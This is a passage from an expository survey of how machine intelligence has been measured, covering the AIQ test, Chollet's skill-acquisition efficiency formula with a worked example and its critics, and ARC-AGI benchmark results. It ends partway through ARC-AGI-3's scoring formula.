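*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed sampling games instead of arbitrary environments. Games have a natural reward, the score, and people can easily understand what a player is doing. The tester would generate games in a game description language, a programming language in which every valid program is a game, and would generate shorter descriptions more often. The complexity of a game would be the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, as in Kt, but without searching for the shortest description. If a game had a built-in opponent such as Deep Blue, the opponent's code and computing time would count too.

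The game description language serves as the reference machine, and existing languages differ greatly. A definition of noughts and crosses fills two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but takes only six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. A test that used Ludi would therefore give noughts and crosses far more weight.

Schaul and colleagues also wanted to limit how long an agent can think, which Legg and Hutter's measure does not do. They rejected dividing an agent's reward by the time it uses, because a program that made random moves extremely fast could turn a tiny reward into a huge score. Instead, each agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game and divides it between a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, and an evaluation phase, in which they do. The agent decides when to switch and cannot switch back. This lets it experiment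 without being penalised, and it gives the agent no reason to play badly at first on purpose, as a test of improvement would. The resulting score differs from universal intelligence, which is lowered by every reward an agent misses while learning.

One objection is that most randomly generated games would be pointless. Schaul and colleagues reply that every agent fails at the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent masters the trivial ones, so the interesting games decide the ranking. This is a good reply if the test is long enough, but a short test might include few interesting games, and luck would then strongly affect the ranking. Schaul and colleagues suggest checking games for playability beforehand, but they sketched their test and did not build it.

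### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It stays closer to the original formula than the anytime test does, because its environments are random programs. The programs are written in BF, a language with only eight symbols, each of which is a basic instruction such as adding one to the current memory cell, moving to the next cell, or repeating a group of instructions. They chose BF because random programs are easy to generate in it, and they added an instruction that writes a random symbol so that environments could involve chance.

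The test works as follows:

1. Choose symbols at random until the symbol that ends a program comes up. Remove pointless code, such as adding one and immediately subtracting it. Discard the program if it has no instruction for reading the agent's actions or none for writing output.
2. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle the program receives the agent's actions so far. Its first output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and its second is the observation.
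3. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle.
4. Run the program twice, once with the rewards as given and once with their signs reversed.
5. Do this for thousands of programs and average the results.

In symbols, the estimated score is

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) := \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}(\pi,p_i)$$

where p_1 to p_N are the sampled programs and V̂(π, p_i) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with program p_i. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) has gone because random sampling already does its job: each extra bit of length halves the chance of drawing a particular program. Nobody has to calculate the complexity of anything, so the test avoids the trillions of program runs that the C-test could need. In exchange, the tester never knows how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

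The limit of 1,000 steps deals with programs that never halt by treating them like programs that are merely slow. Legg and Veness also stop a program for the rest of the cycle as soon as it tries to write more output than the test needs. With this rule, about 90% of programs finish each cycle within the limit.

Reversing the rewards in a second run cancels the score of an agent that ignores its rewards. Suppose the agent has five possible actions, numbered 0 to 4, and a program copies the latest action to the output as the reward. In the first run, action 0 gives −100 and action 4 gives +100. An agent that always chooses 4 gets +100 per cycle in the first run and −100 in the second, which averages to zero. An agent that learns from its rewards will soon choose 4 in the first run and 0 in the second, and will average nearly 100.

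Any agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both runs, so its expected score is zero. The AIQ test therefore had the symmetry between reward and punishment that Alexander and colleagues later recommended. In environments where the agent's actions make no difference, the rewards from the two runs also cancel out, so even a perfect agent would score below 100.

### How simple agents scored

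Legg and Veness tested six agents. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, their scores came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Estimates how much present and future reward follows each action in each situation (basic Q-learning) |
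| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions that led up to it |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by averaging over many models and sampling possible futures |

Random scored zero, as it should. The other agents ranked in the order most researchers would have predicted, which supports Legg and Hutter's informal argument that more flexible agents get higher scores. Legg and Veness used 10,000 programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which took too much computing time.

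In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complicated model takes longer to learn. Episode length, which is not a setting in Legg and Hutter's formula, can therefore change which agent counts as the most intelligent.

Legg and Veness also varied the test by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, lengthening the observations, swapping the order of reward and observation, and raising the limit on computing steps. None of these changes made a qualitative difference to the results. They were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only language they tried, because it would be an odd coincidence if their first choice had been unusually favourable. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on one language and a handful of related agents.

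They were more confident about very powerful agents, and wrote that AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if it can first train on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later work casts doubt on this, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior would also follow the policy that prior favors during training.

For *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Ondřej Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, perhaps because Legg and Veness had not published the exact settings they used for it. With five symbols, the agents ranked in the same order as before when compared by their best scores.

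In Vadinský's version, increasing the number of symbols, and so the number of possible actions, lowered every agent's score except Freq's. MC-AIXI's score fell the most, and the ranking changed. This shows in practice that results depend on the reference machine, even when the change is much smaller than switching to another language. But Vadinský had tuned the agents for five symbols, and better settings might have restored the original order.

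Vadinský also tested 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI, which averaged 47.5 points in episodes of 100,000 cycles. Versions that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned further averaged 49.5. This agrees with Legg and Hutter's example of the playground slide, where an agent has to look past the next reward. Among the better versions, those that could use up to about 8 bits of recent history did slightly better than those that could use 16 or 32, which fits the idea that a larger memory takes longer to fill.

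The averages for different groups of MC-AIXI settings ranged from about 27 to 52. Vadinský found that an agent's settings often made more difference than the choice of agent. A fair comparison therefore requires searching for good settings for each agent, which multiplies an already large amount of computing. The published version of the study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), concludes that the AIQ test seems reliable but may not be complex enough, because the differences between agents are small.

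Vadinský and Zeman (2024) got a similar result more recently in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*. They compared Q-learning, which dates from 1989, with two newer methods that use neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. All three reached about the same maximum score with enough training, but their scores differed widely early on, when Q-learning did better than the other two. The main advantage of neural networks is that they can handle complicated inputs such as images, which doesn't help in an environment that sends one of five symbols.

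### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test to 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The test was a simplified version of the anytime test, without adaptive difficulty.

Each person completed seven environments, each with three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved among the cells, each repeating the same fixed sequence of moves. Subjects received a positive reward for landing on the same cell as Good and a negative one for landing on the same cell as Evil, but nobody told them which character was which. The cells appeared as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have identified Evil. The smallest environment lasted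 20 steps and the largest 80, and the whole test took about 20 minutes.

On the scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse when the characters followed more complex patterns, but the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44).

Twenty people are too few to show that humans and Q-learning are equally good at this task, but enough to rule out a big human advantage. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a human lead of about 0.05. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and humans.

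Several features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and used the best. The environments were also small enough for Q-learning to keep a record of nearly every situation, and the characters never reacted to what the subject did. People are good at applying what they learned in one task to the next, but here each environment was unrelated to the last. Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure of the environments suited algorithms better than people. They also pointed out that the environments did not come from a universal programming language, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would do on the AIQ test.

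Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the universal distribution more than these details. This distribution gives most of its weight to very simple patterns, and they argued that even its complex environments rarely contain rich interaction. They recommended giving more weight to environments that involve other agents or in which knowledge builds up over time.

The result also fits Legg and Hutter's suggestion that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high as people. On this reading, the test may have been right, and people may have no great advantage in worlds nothing like their own. Rejecting a test because it doesn't rank people well above a simple program makes human intuition the standard, which a universal measure was supposed to make unnecessary. But a test that cannot detect the abilities that let people do science or run a company is missing something that nearly everyone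 means by intelligence. If the universal prior gives those abilities little weight, that is a reason to weight environments differently.

### Why language models have no meaningful score

In 2018, Vadinský (*An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*) judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available. But there appears to be no meaningful estimate of universal intelligence for any current language model. Developers and researchers mostly compare these models on fixed sets of tasks or on puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI.

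Running time is one obstacle. A test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles for each would require a billion decisions. A model that made ten decisions a second would need about three years, although many copies could share the work. Episodes of 1,000 cycles would reduce the total to ten million decisions, but MC-AIXI's results show that short episodes can change the ranking.

It would also be unclear whether a score belonged to the language model itself or to the model combined with its instructions and tools. Q-learning has a built-in place for the reward, but the tester has to tell a language model in words that a certain number is a reward and that it should collect as much as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards partly so that a test would not depend on instructions like these. The wording could affect the score a lot, as it did for GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. The tester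 would also have to decide how much of the history to show the model and whether to let it write and run programs. Each combination of these choices would in effect be a different agent with its own score.

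## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

The AIQ test and similar tests score an agent on the reward it collects, whether it learned how to collect that reward or knew from the start. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that a measure of intelligence should capture this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle tests based on Chollet's paper, still uses this definition. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

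### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well is probably good at other things too, because they had to learn chess using abilities that have other uses. Chollet points out that people wrongly extend this inference to machines. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, and IBM's engineers gave it its method of playing, so its victories were evidence of their intelligence.

A system can gain skill from training data as well as from built-in knowledge. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has met together with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action stored with it. This program hardly generalises, but it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited examples, because they can keep adding examples until every possible situation is close to a stored one. The extra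 examples improve its play without making it better at learning.

Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, which trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, some non-champion players found strategies that beat it repeatedly. Chollet took this as a sign that skill gained through huge amounts of training is brittle. The example is less clear-cut than the look-up program, since OpenAI Five won more than 99% of its public games.

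Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. The new tasks have to be new to the developers as well as to the system. A chess program constantly encounters positions that nobody has seen before, but its developers knew it would play chess and prepared it for that.

The argument resembles Block's story about Jones, who appeared to play brilliant chess by copying grandmasters' moves. Someone who only wants the work done can answer Chollet as Legg and Hutter answered Block, by saying that it doesn't matter where the skill came from. That answer is good if developers can list the tasks in advance. If the work keeps changing, even this person has a reason to care how a system gets its skill, because developers have to build in the skill again for each new task, whereas a system that learns efficiently can pick it up with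 little help.

### Chollet's disagreement with Legg and Hutter

Chollet finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition. To "achieve goals" is to have skill at particular tasks. Doing so "in a wide range of environments" requires generality, and therefore learning, since the agent may not know the environments in advance. He compares these ideas to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems. Chollet's measure is an attempt to isolate fluid intelligence.

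Chollet lists universal intelligence, AIXI and the C-test as earlier definitions that also use the mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity, but says his own takes a very different perspective. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, instead describes Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's. Legg and Hutter use complexity to decide how much each environment counts, while Chollet uses it to work out how much of a solution someone had to give the system.

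Chollet also rejects universal intelligence as a goal for AI research. He compares the mind to the human body, which can play the piano and swim the English Channel although it did not evolve for either, but which cannot cope with every physical task. He gives evidence that the mind is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle navigation and shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions and less well in three, and are effectively helpless in four.

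Chollet therefore argues that a measure of general intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the human range is the sensible one for AI research. He adds that people would take no interest in a system whose abilities did not overlap with their own, and would not even recognise it as intelligent. A fair comparison between people and machines also requires tests that rely only on knowledge both can have. Chollet proposes limiting that knowledge to what humans appear to have from birth or very early childhood, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose.

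Chollet's examples show that human intelligence is not universal, but Legg and Hutter never claimed that it was. The examples also show that a universal measure might rank people lower than they expect, but not that such a measure is impossible. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, in which people and Q-learning tied, is better support for Chollet.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that a human standard makes the definition anthropocentric. But Chollet's idea of efficiency doesn't depend on his choice of tasks, and one could apply his formula to Legg and Hutter's environments. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) mentions a recent proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to measure skill acquisition without using human cognition as the reference point.

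### The formal definition

Chollet separates the system that learns from the thing it produces, which he calls a skill program. A skill program takes in a situation, such as a chess position, and gives a response, such as a move. Training on a task goes as follows:

1. The task presents a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program, which responds to the situation.
3. The task scores the response and sends back feedback, which may be incomplete.
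4. The system uses the feedback to update itself, and the next round begins.

The curriculum is the full record of these rounds. When training ends, the system writes a final skill program, which then runs in an evaluation without further help from the system. The program's total score in the evaluation is its skill. Each task T has a skill threshold, θ, and a program that reaches it counts as a solution.

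Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold, and K(S) its Kolmogorov complexity. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input. This length is close to zero if x contains all of S, and about equal to K(S) if x is unrelated to S. Chollet uses these lengths to define three fractions.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that someone could not get from the simplest program that fits the training:

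$$GD=\frac{K(S\mid S_{\text{train}},\,I_0)}{K(S)}$$

S_train is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations, and I_0 is the system before training. Suppose a driving program has been trained only on dry roads. The shortest program that drives perfectly on dry roads does not account for ice, so an evaluation in winter has high generalisation difficulty. The difficulty would be zero if S_train were already good enough for the evaluation, or if the developers had built the solution into the system.

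Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training:

$$P=\frac{K(S)-K(S\mid I_0)}{K(S)}$$

Experience is the share that the training data supplied:

$$E=\frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t\big[K(S\mid I_t)-K(S\mid I_t,d_t)\big]$$

Here I_t is the system in round t, and d_t is the data it receives in that round. Experience therefore counts only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the system. Irrelevant or already known information adds nothing, however much of it the system receives.

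The system's intelligence is then

$$\text{Intelligence}=\underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each curriculum C that leads the system to a solution, the formula divides the generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. It then averages these ratios, weighting each by p_C, the probability of that curriculum. Curricula that do not lead to a solution add nothing, so a system that only sometimes succeeds gets a lower score. The formula multiplies the result by the skill threshold θ_T and by ω_T, the value the tester places on that skill. The final score is the average over all tasks in the chosen range.

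### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and 500 of those bits could not be worked out from the simplest program that fits the training. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5. System A starts with 400 bits of relevant information and gets another 400 from its training. System B starts with 100 and gets another 100. Both systems always reach the threshold. For simplicity, the threshold and the value of the task are each set to 1. A third system, the expert, has the whole solution built in.

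| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Expert | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

B scores four times as high as A because it reached the same skill with a quarter of the information. The expert scores zero, although it is as skilled as either of them. Chollet's look-up program would also score close to zero, because its stored examples cover the evaluation and it barely has to generalise.

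The example holds generalisation difficulty at 0.5 for both learners to show the effect of priors and experience. In the full definition, the difficulty also depends on what the system knew at the start, so A's extra knowledge might lower it and widen the gap.

The numbers also show a problem with the formula. A and B each needed a 1,000-bit solution, but A had only 800 bits of information about it and B only 200, and computation cannot supply the rest. If a system reliably works out S from its initial state and its data, then those two together contain S, give or take a small constant. Its priors and experience must therefore add up to at least about 1. Generalisation difficulty is never much above 1, so the system's ratio cannot be either. B could get 2.5 only if it was lucky, or if it reached the threshold with a program that has little in common with the shortest one. In the second case,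 the formula does not count the information B needed for that program, so B may look efficient without being so.

The formula can still distinguish efficient learners from inefficient ones. A system that forgets what it has seen has to receive the same information again, which counts as more experience each time. But the idea of turning a little information into a lot of skill is more persuasive in words than in the formula.

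### Measuring what a system already knows

Chollet's quantities are incomputable because they use Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter answer this kind of complaint by comparing intelligence to randomness, and their answer would also work for Chollet. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to have a clean definition and admit that every test of it is imperfect.

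But Chollet's measure is harder to approximate than universal intelligence. Legg and Veness could sample random programs and observe what the agent did. Chollet's formula requires the tester to find the shortest solution to each task and work out how much of it was already present in the system. For a person, this would mean identifying the relevant parts of a lifetime of experience. For a language model, it would mean searching an enormous set of trained parameters for anything that would shorten the solution.

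A tester can avoid this problem by controlling prior knowledge and experience instead of measuring them. Chollet recommends that testers state what prior knowledge a test assumes, give every participant the same few examples, and use tasks the developers have not seen. If participants have about the same prior knowledge and experience, differences in their skill reflect differences in efficiency. This works only to the extent that the developers did not prepare their system for similar tasks, which the tester usually cannot verify.

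*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* instead builds small worlds from combinations of known rules. The researchers leave some rules out of training, and the difficulty of generalising depends on which rules they leave out and how many. This makes generalisation computable, but they describe three of their four levels as tests only of what Chollet calls local generalisation, handling new cases of a familiar type. They describe the fourth as a small step towards something broader.

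Because Chollet's measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, it also depends on the choice of reference machine, though less than Legg and Hutter's score does. Changing the machine can alter each complexity by a constant, but Chollet divides by the length of the solution, and Legg and Hutter's score has no similar step. If the constant is 100 bits and the solution is 100,000 bits long, the fractions hardly change. For a solution of 200 bits, they could change completely.

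### Who chooses the tasks

The value ω_T that the tester places on each task has no objective basis, and Chollet calls it the subjective frame of reference of his definition. A tester who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives a high value to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. The tester also sets the thresholds and decides which tasks are in the range. By choosing the values, thresholds and tasks, a tester could make almost any learner come first, much as Hibbard did with reference machines.

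Legg and Hutter's measure depends on a similar choice, but theirs is a technical decision about a programming language. Chollet's version is easier to argue about, because anybody can see when a test gives no value to conversation or physical work, and object, while the biases of a reference machine are much harder to see. So Chollet's definition is more openly subjective, and unlike theirs, it isn't meant to rank all possible minds on one scale.

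Bennett calls both measures highly subjective for a different reason: they treat intelligence as a property of software. A program acts through hardware, and its surroundings, including its users, determine whether the result counts as a success. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware and the standard for success, so Bennett thinks claims about the program alone are pointless. This is a fair warning against calling software intelligent without specifying what it runs on. It is less of a problem for an actual test, where the tester observes the program, hardware and surroundings together.

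Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared several families of AGI definitions using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim that AI systems had already reached AGI, because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, held up only under definitions based on performance, not under those based on acquiring skills. Aguilera Briones argues that these definitions measure different quantities, so further evidence about what the systems can do would not settle the dispute over AGI.

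### Quick learners with little skill

Chen mainly objects that learning efficiency is not what people usually mean by intelligence. Many studies have found that children learn better than adults, so by this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Chollet could accept part of this. His formula makes education look like a disadvantage, because a physicist starts a physics problem with more of the solution than a teenager does and gets less credit for solving it. But this follows from measuring fluid intelligence, and IQ tests also adjust for age rather than just counting what people know. The objection is more serious for anyone who defines intelligence entirely as learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes the more cautious position that efficiency in acquiring skills is certainly a manifestation of intelligence but probably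 not all of it.

Chen also points out that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would put them far ahead of people. But this is a comparison of speed, and Chollet's formula measures how much information a learner needs. A machine that processes information much faster than a person may still need far more of it to learn the same skill.

Efficiency is harder to compare when one student learns quickly until reaching 90% of the material and then slows down, while another starts slowly but is faster from there on. Chen says that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula avoids this assumption by using a threshold, but the choice of threshold can then determine which student ranks higher. Suppose the first student needs 100 examples to reach 90% and 1,000 to reach 95%, while the second needs 200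 and 300. The first student is more efficient if the threshold is 90%, but the second is more efficient if it is 95%.

The threshold also allows an efficient learner to outrank one that becomes more skilled. Suppose two systems learn to diagnose diseases, and the threshold is 60% accuracy. One reaches it with very little data but never improves further, while the other needs twice as much data but goes on to reach 95%. The first gets the higher score because skill above the threshold doesn't count. Chollet offers an alternative version that counts only the highest possible skill, but it gives no credit to a system that falls just short of that maximum.

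Averaging across tasks can cause a similar problem. A system that scores 0.9 on one task and zero on nine others averages 0.09, which beats a system that solves all ten but scores 0.08 on each. A hospital would want the more accurate system, and most employers would want the more versatile one. Chen worries that research guided by this definition would neglect the accurate models that people need. A tester can reduce the problem by setting high thresholds and reporting skill separately, but then efficiency is only one of several results.

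### Learning speed in the two measures

Legg and Hutter's measure already rewards fast learning. They note that an agent might eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions, so speed had to matter. They say their score tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, and that a fast learner is in a sense "data efficient". Genewein and colleagues go further and describe AIXI as more data-efficient than superintelligence as they define it.

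Suppose an agent in the environment that offers 1/1000 in each of 1,000 rounds earns nothing until it has worked out what to do. An agent that needs 10 rounds collects 0.99 in total, and one that needs 500 collects 0.5. Chollet's measure would normally also rank the faster learner higher. But an expert that knew what to do from the start collects 1.0, which ranks it above both under Legg and Hutter's measure, while it scores zero under Chollet's.

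Built-in knowledge of one game adds very little to an agent's total on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure covers many environments. But a large enough look-up table can still score almost as high as AIXI. The same table would score close to zero on Chollet's measure for every task it covers. The two definitions differ most clearly here because Legg and Hutter's measure lowers an agent's score for the reward it misses while learning, whereas Chollet's lowers it for the information the agent uses, including what it started with.

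Mistakes also have different consequences. In Legg and Hutter's environments, they can reduce reward, sometimes permanently. In Chollet's version, only the final skill program's results count, so a system can fail in training without penalty. He suggests that the formula could also include risk, time, energy and computation, but leaves them out.

The measures also differ in how they treat Occam's razor. Following it raises an agent's score on average under Legg and Hutter's measure. But a learner that always adopts the simplest program that fits its training scores zero under Chollet's formula, because generalisation difficulty is zero wherever that program works, and the learner fails everywhere else. A good learner has to prepare for situations that were not in its training, like a driver who has practised only in summer but expects ice. The training cannot fully specify what to prepare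 for, so some of that preparation has to come from prior knowledge, which lowers the score under Chollet's formula.

### How much optimisation is left

Chollet's formula still includes performance. Each task has a scoring function, a solution is a program that scores highly enough, and a system that solves nothing has no intelligence on this measure. One could describe his training and evaluation as an environment of Legg and Hutter's kind, in which the agent gets reward only during the evaluation. His main change is to divide success by the information used to achieve it. Aguilera Briones writes that Chollet rejects performance as the unit of measurement, which is true of how he ranks systems, since the expert in the example performs perfectly and scores zero.

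*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) combines the two ideas. It starts from Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, and defines an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge. Apart from the efficiency and the limit on knowledge, this is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition.

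Chollet's definition loosens the connection between intelligence and goal pursuit. Legg and Hutter score an agent that keeps acting to collect reward, while Chollet scores the system that writes the skill program. That system could be a training procedure that stops once the program is finished. The program might pursue a goal, as a chess program does, or it might only label pictures. High efficiency does not show which kind of program a system will produce, or whether the system would ever set itself a task.

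Chollet's definition therefore drops the requirement that an intelligent system be a persistent optimiser, but it still treats success at a task as the evidence of intelligence, and someone other than the system still chooses the task. A system that could learn anything but did not try to score well would score zero on Chollet's measure and would do badly on Legg and Hutter's.

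## What the ARC-AGI tests have shown

Chollet published a test together with his definition. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. Language models scored close to zero on each version when it came out. By December 2026, the best systems scored 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers disagree about whether the systems became better at reasoning, used a lot of computation to search for answers, or practised on similar puzzles.

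### A puzzle made of coloured grids

An ARC task usually starts with two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then sees a new input grid and has to construct the matching output, including its height and width. Only a completely correct grid counts. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and there are ten colours.

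In one task, the solver has to extend a diagonal line until it touches a red obstacle and then make the line bounce off. In another, the solver has to count the shapes in a grid and pick the most common one. No text explains either rule.

The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the early-childhood knowledge that Chollet wanted tests to rely on. Solvers need basic ideas about objects and purposes, and they need to know how to count to about ten and what it means to rotate, mirror or enclose a shape. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the tasks contain no language because a test in English would disadvantage any person or machine that had not learned English.

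### Which parts of Chollet's formula the test measures

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 do not measure generalisation difficulty, priors or experience, the three main quantities in Chollet's formula. The score is the share of tasks solved, with every task counted equally.

The ARC-AGI designers followed Chollet's advice and tried to control for priors and experience. Each task has its own rule, and people wrote most of them by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated tasks. ARC Prize also keeps some tasks private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

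These controls do not cover practice before the test, and a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles to train a system on. Chollet also acknowledged in 2019 that he had not measured how far the evaluation tasks differed from the public training tasks, and that nobody had shown that success on the test predicts success at anything else.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

The early human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 was thin. Two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%.

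The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% with a brute-force search, which tries combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fits the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that the competition's entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by this method. Much of the test could therefore be solved by trial and error.

The language models GPT-3 and GPT-4o scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and 5% in 2024, respectively, although developers had scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold over roughly that period. This fitted Chollet's view that more training data increases skill without improving the ability to learn. The winners of the 2024 competition reached 53.5% by continuing to train their model on each task's examples during the test.

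In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings:

| Samples per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The dollar figures for o3 are rough, since ARC Prize has revised them as OpenAI's prices changed, and Chollet and colleagues put the same two runs at about $200 and $20,000 per task. The ratio of computation between the runs is more reliable. The second run used about 172 times as much computation as the first and scored 12 percentage points higher.

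Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that o3 builds a new method for each task by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by what it learned in training. He did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

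### ARC-AGI-2 and the cost of each point

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but most tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and place each one in the hole that matches its shape. The designers tried to choose tasks that brute-force search could not solve.

For this version, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public. At least two people solved every task in the evaluation sets, so ARC Prize describes the test as fully solvable by humans. A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, since the testers got 66% of the grids they attempted right. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per task.

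In May 2025, the same o3 that scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the designers treat anything below 5% as noise. By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) had verified much higher scores, at very different prices:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
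| Gemini 3 Pro with a program that makes it check and revise its answers | 54% | about $30 |

ARC Prize concluded that reaching a high score was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still needed new scientific ideas. A year later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the competition had passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, well above the human testers' average, though the people and the program did not work on identical sets of tasks. Such entries are also cheap to run, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget for competition entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

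### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours, which changes only when the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

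*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes how the designers kept them different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, since two games with similar solutions have a short joint program. The designers also aimed for levels that a player making random moves would beat less than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels.

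The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and an AI system takes a larger number, a, its score for the level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

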